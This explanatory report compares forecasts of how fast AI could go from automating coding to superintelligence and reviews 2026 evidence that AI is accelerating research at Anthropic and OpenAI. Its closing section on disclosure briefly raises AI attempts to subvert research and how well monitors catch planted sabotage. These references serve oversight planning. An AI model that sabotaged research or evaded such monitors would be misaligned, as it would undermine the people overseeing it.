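One part of the interval in *AI 2027*, from a superhuman coder to an AI researcher better than any person, also has an outside estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland put this part at 0.3 years, with a 90th percentile of 0.95. The outside estimate, an average of four forecasts from the company FutureSearch, is nearly twice as long at 0.55 years, with a range from zero to 2.1.

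### Where Davidson's three years comes from

Davidson's model measures the inputs to AI in "effective compute", which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. He expected the effective compute in the largest training runs to grow more than fivefold a year, and possibly a hundredfold a year, as AI advanced from the lower level to the higher one.

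AI would take 5.7 years to cross the gap with fivefold annual growth, and two years with hundredfold growth. His median of three years corresponds to roughly twentyfold annual growth. In his simulations, AI's contribution to research cuts the time by a factor of about 2.5.

The gap might be much smaller than 10,000. Davidson considers a comparison with chimpanzees, which perhaps could not do 20% of human cognitive tasks even if evolution had prepared them for it. Human brains have only about three times as many connections between neurons. A model three times as large, with three times as much training data, needs about ten times the compute. At fivefold growth a year, AI would cross a tenfold gap in 17 months.

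On the other hand, machines often do part of a job by methods that don't lead to the rest of it. Davidson suggests that we may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, without getting close to automating everything. AI might similarly do 20% of today's tasks by exploiting its memory and the abundant training data for some kinds of work, in which case the gap could be very wide.

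His figures also depend heavily on how much compute human-level AI would need. His median estimate was 10^36 calculations using the algorithms of 2020. If he lowered it to 10^31, the chance of a takeoff in under a year would rise from 25% to 40%, and the chance of one in under three years from 50% to 70%. If human-level AI is easier to build than he thought, we should expect it sooner, with less time between the milestones.

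### Where the one year in *AI 2027* comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide takeoff into three steps. For each step, they guess how long people would need without AI and with a fixed stock of chips, and how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of the step. The calendar times below are a rough reconstruction from their central figures, assuming the speed-up rises by a constant percentage with each year's worth of human work.

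| Step | People alone | Speed-up factor | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

The forecast compresses 118 years of human research into about ten months. In its simulation, which draws from the full range of each guess, the median date for superintelligence is 13 months after the superhuman coder arrives.

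The first speed-up factor is only 5 because much of research isn't programming. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes programming about 100 times faster, but people would still have to wait for experiments to run, work out what the results mean and decide what to try next. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a more sceptical account, stresses that the much larger speed-ups later in the scenario must also apply to the time spent training models, which is a demanding assumption.

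The result is most sensitive to the last step. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for it runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work. If the true figure were 950 years instead of 95, takeoff would last about 17 months longer. At a million, the step would take almost 1,700 calendar years even with the speed-ups. Cutting the superhuman coder's speed-up from 5 to 2 adds only about four months. The headline figure of a year therefore depends on a guess about the difficulty of a task that nobody has started. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

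### What changed in the new model

The December 2025 model centres on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Once AI does all the programming, choosing better experiments matters more than writing code faster, because compute for experiments is scarce.

The earlier model assumed that each doubling of the speed-up factor would take about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long if research taste were the only thing improving. Going from a speed-up of 5 to 2,000 takes almost nine doublings. If the first took one month, nine would take a little over three months at the old rate and almost 21 months at the new one. Takeoffs in the new model are faster than this suggests, because the company also keeps getting more chips.

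Most of the change comes from a new estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste, which the forecasters based on how fast AI has moved through the range of human ability on other measures. Research taste may not follow those precedents. In 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the doublings get faster from improvements in taste alone, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*.

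Lifland then raised the model's 43% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in under three years to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, factories and the wider economy. He also thought companies with plenty of AI labour might turn to research that needs less compute. These considerations made little difference to the chance of getting there in under one year, which he raised only from 26% to 30%.

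Kokotajlo also moved some probability towards faster takeoffs, but said he trusted the model less on takeoff than on when AI would arrive. He did not expect much evidence about takeoff within the following year, and thought disputes over how to model it mattered more than the values of particular inputs. He questioned the model's finding that takeoff tends to be faster if AI arrives early. He suggested that if AI arrives late, so many chips will have piled up by then that takeoff might be extremely fast.

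### How much progress in the first year?

Davidson and Houlden add an initial speed-up and a ceiling to the growth law from the previous section. Their median estimates are 8 for the initial speed-up from full automation and 1.2 for r, the returns to research effort. With these values, AI is somewhat more likely than not to make three years' worth of progress in one year. The value of r matters somewhat more than the initial speed-up, although a large or small speed-up can change the outcome when r is close to 1.

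The ceiling lowers the chance of three years' progress by only five to ten percentage points, because the limits are probably much further away than that. It matters more for extreme outcomes. To estimate the ceiling, the researchers asked people how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. In a discussion of the paper, one of the researchers agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulations allow, and that a wider range would make a dramatic explosion more likely.

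Greenblatt's median is more dramatic. He expected progress to become perhaps 20 times as fast for a few months or years, with software improving by a factor of 100,000 to a million in the first year after full automation. At threefold a year, that would normally take ten to 13 years. Davidson and Houlden give only a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one, so Greenblatt's middle case is close to their extreme one. (The difference is smaller if one counts ordinary progress from new chips as well as from software, because each ordinary year then contains more progress.)

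Yet at Greenblatt's 25th percentile, progress after full automation is barely faster than before. He thought the most likely reason was a shortage of compute for experiments. His rough impression was that OpenAI used about half its compute for experiments, a quarter for large training runs and a quarter for serving customers. After automation, he imagined three-fifths going to experiments, a fifth to training and a fifth to running the AI workers, with almost none left for customers. Even then, the compute for experiments would grow by only a fifth while the number of researchers grew enormously.

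Neither estimate directly gives the length of the window. If AI became uncontrollable after three years' worth of further progress, the window would last less than a year in Davidson and Houlden's central case. If it took ten years' worth, their odds would favour a longer window.

### Could it be over in days or weeks?

A takeoff of days or weeks would leave no usable window. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, an early and influential argument for fast takeoff, gives no calibrated estimate of how long takeoff would last.

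The numerical models suggest that a takeoff could take less than three months, but probably not just days. Davidson gave about a 10% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in less than three months, and called this figure especially shaky. The lower end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range is also three months. To fit their 118 years of human research into a week, AI would have to speed up research about 6,000-fold from the first day. They expect even superintelligence to speed it up only 2,000-fold. Training runs also currently take months.

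This reply fails if very little work remains when AI research becomes automated. Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be as good as the best human researchers, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate. A similar leap could happen later if AI lacked only one ability and then gained it. Average rates of progress don't rule out such leaps, but a leap would require the remaining steps to be far shorter than most of the forecasters think.

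### Could AI take decades to matter?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through important parts of society over decades, as earlier technologies did. If they are right, institutions will have time to adapt in the usual way, so there is no short window to plan around.

Their main evidence is that adoption is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children, and found that most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

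They also think there are limits to how fast learning can happen. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers couldn't safely let them practise freely on public roads. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, which societies will rightly restrict.

AI Futures Project replied that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. It argued that the hospital tools belong to an earlier kind of AI that took committees and large contracts to install, while anyone can open a chatbot. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. On speed limits, it noted that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. If AI needs two decades, it argued,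 that is because AI learns inefficiently from data, and this could improve.

The adoption figures are weak evidence, because they count everyone who uses AI, however little. Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is still doing the doctor's job. The point about driving is stronger, but it shows only that faster learning is possible, not that developers will achieve it soon.

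The more important disagreement is over where the danger comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, so they don't consider the speed of research inside AI companies directly relevant. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive events to happen inside those companies, which face little regulation and already use their newest models. On this view, the software loop would not slow down even if hospitals took 20 years to adopt AI.

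Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* says that for a takeoff to last decades, a lack of compute would have to hold back AI research, and slow construction and regulation would have to hold back the rest of the economy, including the chip factories that could relieve the shortage. It counters that better researchers get more out of the same compute, and that about half of the gains from scaling AI since 2020 came from better algorithms. Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter, also rewrote several drafts of *AI 2027*, so he is defending a forecast he worked on.

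Many growth economists also expect modest effects. On the no-takeoff view in Planned Obsolescence, AGI would keep the richest economies growing at 2% a year for a while longer, or perhaps add half a percentage point. Such a forecast could be right about the economy for years and still be little use for forecasting the window, because AI's abilities may grow faster than its economic effects. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of economic tasks to being able to do more than 95% in only three years, but to take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% to doing more than 95%. He gave a 15% chance that AI able to disempower humanity would exist before AI added even $3 trillion a year to the world economy.

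The window could therefore be short even if AI diffuses slowly. To rule that out, the sceptics would also have to show that progress inside AI companies will stay slow, and their evidence for this is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers have often crowded around popular ideas, and that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. They expect automation to increase gradually. Progress in Kokotajlo and Lifland's model is also gradual, in that it has no jumps, but it becomes very fast.

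### How many independent estimates are there?

There are fewer forecasters than the table suggests, because the same people worked on several of the forecasts. Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, commissioned Davidson's model, which extended an earlier model by Cotra. Kokotajlo wrote most of the summary that accompanied Davidson's model. Davidson then co-wrote the paper with Eth, the paper with Houlden, and the calculation with Chan and colleagues. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on both AI Futures Project models.

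Many of the estimates also use the same growth law and the same data on software progress, so a mistake in either would affect all of them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that most of what is called algorithmic progress might really come from better training data, and much of the rest from a few innovations that help mainly at large scale. Earlier studies mostly ignored both possibilities. Epoch AI also thinks some analyses of a software explosion relied on overly conservative estimates, so correcting the data would not necessarily lengthen the window.

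The new AI Futures Project model is partly independent, because it estimates research taste from AI's progress through the human range instead of taking r from efficiency trends. Greenblatt relied more on judgement about how AI companies work. But these forecasters all read each other's work, and many entered the field because they took a fast takeoff seriously. Lifland told AXRP that slow takeoffs were in some cases harder to analyse and felt less pressing, since people could deal with them later. That is a reasonable way to choose what to study, but it means fast takeoffs have had far more attention.

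We should give little weight to how many central estimates fall near one or two years. The ranges are more informative, because even forecasters who expect a fast takeoff leave a substantial chance that it will take a decade or fizzle out.

### How have earlier forecasts of pace fared?

Nobody can yet check forecasts of how long the window will last. *AI 2027*, for example, has it starting in March 2027. But the same forecasters also predicted how fast AI would approach that point, and enough time has passed to check some of those predictions.

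The older models underestimated the pace of AI progress. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050 for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Davidson's model put human-level AI in 2040 with his original settings. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project.

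*AI 2027* seems to have erred the other way. With Lifland's central settings, its model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicts one in December 2031. About 0.6 years of that five-year shift came from AI progressing more slowly than expected, on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time. Most of the shift came from corrections to the model. The old version effectively assumed that software would not get harder to improve, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. An online critic who writes as titotal also found faults, and the forecasters fixed some of them.

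Their personal forecasts moved less, because Lifland had never fully trusted the model. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to 2030, and Lifland's dates became roughly one to three years later. By the time Lifland spoke to AXRP, he thought his most recent dates might be slightly too late, because of new models and the rapid growth in Anthropic's revenue from its coding product.

Some events in the scenario happened earlier than predicted. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in mid-2025, which the scenario had placed in late 2026. The prediction most relevant to the window was that AI would be making software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. This is hard to score, and even the AI Futures Project said at the end of 2025 that the true speed-up was unclear.

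Greenblatt did well on a shorter forecast. In February 2025 he expected the length of tasks AI could manage to double every two to four months over the next year, faster than the longer-run trend of about six months. By December, the AI Futures Project put the recent doubling time at about four months. Even so, in a later post for Redwood Research, he raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, and warned that his guesses were still unstable.

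## Has the acceleration begun?

People who say that AI is speeding up AI research might mean that it does a large share of the work, that the work goes faster, or that each gain in speed helps produce the next. AI could do most of a company's research tasks without speeding up its progress much, if the remaining tasks took most of the time. It could also double the pace of progress once without leading to further gains, as a good new programming tool might.

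*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress amplifies itself when a number similar to an epidemic's reproduction number is above 1, much as with r in the growth law. More productive research makes progress faster but doesn't determine whether the number is above 1. The number need not cross 1 at any particular level of AI capability, and it can fall back below 1 as research gets harder.

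As of November 2026, AI clearly does much of the work at the leading companies, and progress at Anthropic has probably sped up. There is much less evidence that the acceleration can sustain itself.

### How much of the work does AI do?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means a level of automation that Anthropic calls AL4, at which people still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If those models tend to overrate what AI contributes, the 26% is too high, though a constant bias would distort the rise since February less.

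Even if the 26% is exactly right, we can infer little from it about the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with some independence, now run for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff work. Before June, they ran for fewer hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

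Hours and dollars measure effort rather than results, so OpenAI also had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at what researchers asked of them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. So the "intern" still needs considerable help with tasks shorter than those it is meant to handle. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the agents' output.

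Some of OpenAI's less formal evidence is quite persuasive. Several teams have held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments, and attendance has dropped so far that one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help have also fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the posts moved to. Researchers seem to be getting this help from agents instead.

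Agents do worse at open-ended research with little guidance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A rerun of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. This is only two projects, and both companies have since released stronger models. But METR, which studied Anthropic until late October, also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

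### How much more do researchers get done?

In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's later repeat of the experiment pointed towards a real speed-up, but the results were hard to interpret because many programmers no longer wanted to do some of their tasks without AI.

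The 19% figure applies to the tools of early 2025 and is no guide to today's. The gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured still matters because most newer figures are also self-reports. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the two earlier figures in the table below. The later two come from *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026), which covers METR's interviews and informal polls at Anthropic.

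| Who answered | When | How many times as productive they felt with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers surveyed by METR | Early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 4 |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos 5 | Mid-2026 | About 6 |
| Anthropic staff using its best internal model | Autumn 2026 | About 12 |

The upward trend is more believable than the numbers. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR recommended a bigger sample and more detailed answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

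A researcher who uses AI to run ten analyses that weren't worth doing by hand may truthfully report getting far more done, even if the company's models don't improve any sooner. Similarly, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that increase may not mean the company's models are improving faster.

### Have the public trends bent upwards?

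The most direct way to look for an acceleration is to check whether models are improving faster, as Benjamin Todd pointed out in spring 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he looked at the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from 37 benchmarks. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

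Epoch AI believes the index started rising faster in early 2024. That was before coding agents came into wide use, so AI probably didn't cause much of the change. Since then, the rise has been fairly steady. In September 2026, Epoch AI put it at about 14 points a year over the previous two years. In the 13 months from August 2025, OpenAI's best score rose from 150 (GPT-5) to 167 (GPT-6 Astra), or about 16 points a year. Public models therefore show little sign of a new acceleration.

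METR's time horizon, the other widely used measure, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon was about three and a half hours for GPT-5, about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview shortly afterwards. METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months. In January 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024.

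This change could also have a cause other than AI's help with research. The post *METR Time Horizons* suggests that developers were getting a temporary boost from expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), on which they had previously spent little. Growth would then probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large part of their spending on compute.

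METR's measurements can no longer settle whether the acceleration has begun, because its tasks have become too easy. If a model completes nearly all of them, the results can't show how much longer a task it could manage. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower limit.

Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's index that also includes internal benchmarks. In this version, the size of any acceleration depends heavily on when it is assumed to have begun. Based on scores up to Mythos Preview, progress became 1.9 times as fast as before if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Claude Opus 4.6. The higher figure is based on only a couple of months of progress.

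Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September with a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) that found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the card did estimate a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The newest and most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on staffing, compute, AI use and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

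METR estimates that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

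The unreleased models help explain why the public trend looks steadier. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at released models could see a one-time jump at Mythos without a lasting change in pace, but he thinks the newer internal models rule out that reading. Those models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

METR's estimate is quite uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

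METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other factors also mattered in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI's share alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

Others can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including one critical of Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration overall.

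The finding surprised some people who had expected AI to speed up research eventually. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How staff can be 12 times as productive and progress only twice as fast

AI's help with research speeds up software progress much more than it speeds up the growth of training compute. Figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate of how much faster software would have to improve for capability to rise 1.9 times as fast.

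On Epoch AI's index, a model's score rises by about 6.5 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If software efficiency ordinarily triples each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. The index then rises by 6.5 × ln(13.5), or about 17 points a year, which is close to the actual trend.

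If compute keeps growing at the same rate, effective compute would have to grow about 140-fold a year for the index to rise 1.9 times as fast. That would require software to improve about 31-fold a year, which is slightly more than three years of ordinary progress. So a company whose models improve about twice as fast may be improving its software about three times as fast.

The staff's estimate could be compatible with this. If research effort is the geometric average of labour and experiments, as in an earlier example, making people 12 times as productive raises it by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. But the tools were weaker for most of the year, and the fourfold gain that staff reported in April would only double research effort. The calculation therefore gives somewhat less acceleration over the whole year than METR measured, but METR's estimate is uncertain enough that the two could still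 agree.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems able to pass Cotra's 25% test for full automation, because people still choose the research and correct the agents. The acceleration has started, but by Cotra's standard the window has not yet opened.

### Does the gain feed on itself?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and that AI building AI had sped up progress since the summer. In a note on their paper, METR researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham (2026) write that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require faster-than-exponential growth or complete autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and states, "We are not there yet". METR's findings support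 Amodei's claim about speed, but they don't establish that the process can keep accelerating by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists in all, tried to calculate whether it can. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without more people, chips or other outside inputs. It requires that the following three quantities, multiplied together, exceed 1:

- how much software improves, in the long run, when research effort grows by 1%;
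- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when software improves.

They set the return to research effort at 1, because software and the main research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. For the effect of software on capability, they use the 6.5 points given above. The product exceeds 1 only if each additional point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

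To meet the condition, a one-point gain must bring 15% more research effort. That eventually makes software about 15% better, which adds roughly another point. If effort rises by less, each gain is smaller than the last and the gains die out. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

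There is almost no direct evidence on this effect, so Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April. They spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8, which gives a gain of about 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). With feedback of that strength, a one-point gain leads to about 0.56 further points, then 0.32, and so on, and the total levels off at about 2.3 points, more than double the original improvement.

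They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures only how much faster people do their own tasks, which is just part of research. But a return of 1 may be too low. With the r of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues use, the threshold falls to about 11% per point, and the loop would be only slightly too weak.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. He estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that it would have to be five to ten times stronger. Much of the gap between his estimate and the economists' could be due to different views of how useful AI is today. The table below applies the economists' formula to different estimates of that usefulness, each spread over the same 16 points.

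| How many times as productive AI makes researchers | Gain per index point | How many times stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2% | 7.3 |
| 2 | 4% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 9% | 1.8 |

The lower two values are the range that technical workers gave in METR's survey, and they produce a result that overlaps with Naam's.

The newer claim of a twelvefold gain doesn't necessarily put the loop over the threshold. The gain would be just large enough if it were spread over 16 points, but Opus 4.8 already accounted for those 16 points, and Anthropic's best internal model is presumably stronger. The latest step is more relevant because the strength of the loop can change. Staff felt twice as productive with the internal model as with Mythos 5. Assuming they were right, the loop would now be strong enough if the internal model is less than about 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, but not if the gap is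 larger.

Naam also argued that agents automate only short pieces of research, and that further progress would take exponentially more compute and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a related argument, according to Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

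This is a serious objection to the claim that acceleration can continue without more chips. It is a weaker reason to expect slow progress over the next year or two, while companies can still spend more. Naam's observation that the pace of progress showed no sign of increasing also looks much less convincing now, because he made it in September, before METR published its findings from Anthropic.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more impressed by progress in mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving famous open problems in 2026. He thinks AI research similarly rewards persistence in collecting many easy gains. If most improvements to AI are easy to test, the comparison with mathematics supports expecting a fast loop. It is less relevant to choosing a research direction when the results will take months to arrive. The researchers who rejected the agents' papers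 in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were judging something closer to that kind of choice.

AI might also accelerate progress only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI can improve only some of the algorithms used in training. Suppose two necessary steps each use half the compute. Even if AI cut one step's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the other step. Improvements that are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, are likely to come first, and some of them leave little room for further gains. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

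METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic, though the company redacted the analysis behind this finding. Whitfill and Cunningham say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, but call their calibration "very loose".

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in its study, went further the day after it appeared, arguing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI's work on AI research as a plausible cause. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two, so either Cotra or Anthropic could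 be right.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. We can't tell from METR's average whether it is compounding. The average would be the same whether the pace jumped to 1.9 times the old rate last October and stayed there, or rose steadily over the year from the old rate to 2.8 times that. METR thinks AI's contribution has been growing, which fits a rising pace better. Over the next 12 months, Anthropic would make another 1.9 years' worth of progress if the pace stays at 1.9 times the old rate, and about 3.7 if it keeps rising as steadily as before.

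## How could anyone tell how much time is left?

Although METR could examine Anthropic's internal data, its study did not settle whether the company's progress had jumped once or was speeding up steadily. People planning defences need to know which it is before a study like this can settle the question.

A useful warning has to come early enough to act on and be hard to dismiss. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that signs meeting both conditions are difficult to find. A high test score comes early, but a sceptic can reply that tests are tidier than real work. Evidence that a company's researchers are making discoveries several times as fast is much harder to dismiss, but it may come only after much of the window has passed.

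The warning must also reach people who can act on it. Cotra finds it very plausible that news of an intelligence explosion would leak from the companies, but officials in Washington, London or Brussels can't justify a major decision with a rumour from a San Francisco party. She pictures a society-wide conversation like the one about COVID-19, or the weeks of argument that ended Joe Biden's candidacy after his 2024 debate performance. She thinks it would be powerful if a well-known sceptic such as Arvind Narayanan looked at the data and said he had changed his mind.

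### Why benchmark scores make a poor alarm

Scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, typically rise slowly, then quickly, and then flatten out once AI can do almost all of the tasks. Cotra did not think that a perfect score on every benchmark of late 2025 would show that an AI could take over the world. She expected AI to max out those tests and then the harder ones researchers wrote next, with no particular score marking the point of danger. METR's time-horizon tasks have since become too easy in this way.

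Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that benchmarks also leave out much of what makes research hard, such as vague goals, messy feedback and coordination between projects. A rising score shows that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it still is. (Alan Chan led both this paper and the September 2026 paper behind the 17-month calculation.)

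Published scores can also come late, because companies usually publish them when they release a product but can use the model in their own research long before that. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company sells products only slightly better than its rivals' and keeps its best systems to itself. A milder version of this already happens. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, as Li and colleagues recount.

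Cotra proposes that companies report their best internal scores every three months, whether or not they have launched anything. Alternatively, they could keep publishing scores at launch if they guaranteed that their internal models were never far ahead of their public ones. She doubts that scores alone would make anyone sound the alarm, so she also wants a real-world measure. She thinks the best one is whether a company is finding new insights faster than before, which she calls "a very late but also very clear signal".

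### What companies could disclose

A company could report many things about its use of AI that fall between test scores and a visible acceleration. Cotra's list overlaps with the 14 metrics that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose and with the reporting requirements that Chan and colleagues suggested to governments in September.

| What to report | Cotra | Chan, Padarath and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
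|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Best internal scores, every three months | Scores on AI research tasks, compared with people's | – |
| AI's share of the work | Code changes mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI | How researchers spend their time; what AI may do without approval | Share of research contributions AI produces |
| AI's part in major decisions | How much authority AI has in practice | A survey each time such a decision comes up | Where and how companies use AI in them |
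| Effect on speed | Internal trials, staff estimates | Trials, staff estimates, gains in software efficiency | Gains in software efficiency |
| Safety incidents | The most worrying cases of misbehaviour | Number and severity of AI's attempts to subvert research | Incidents involving internal AI |
| Spending | – | How the company divides its compute; compute's share of research spending | Split between people, experiments and AI labour |
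| Oversight | – | How much planted sabotage the monitors catch; how many defects remain in AI's work | How companies oversee internal AI |

Cotra is especially interested in code changes that AI both writes and reviews. Chief executives already boast about how much of their code AI writes, but if people still check every change, their checking limits how fast the work can go. For progress to become extremely fast, AI would have to do most of the management, approval and review as well. A rise in the share of a company's code changes that AI both writes and reviews would therefore suggest that AI has become more capable and that the company has begun to defer to it.

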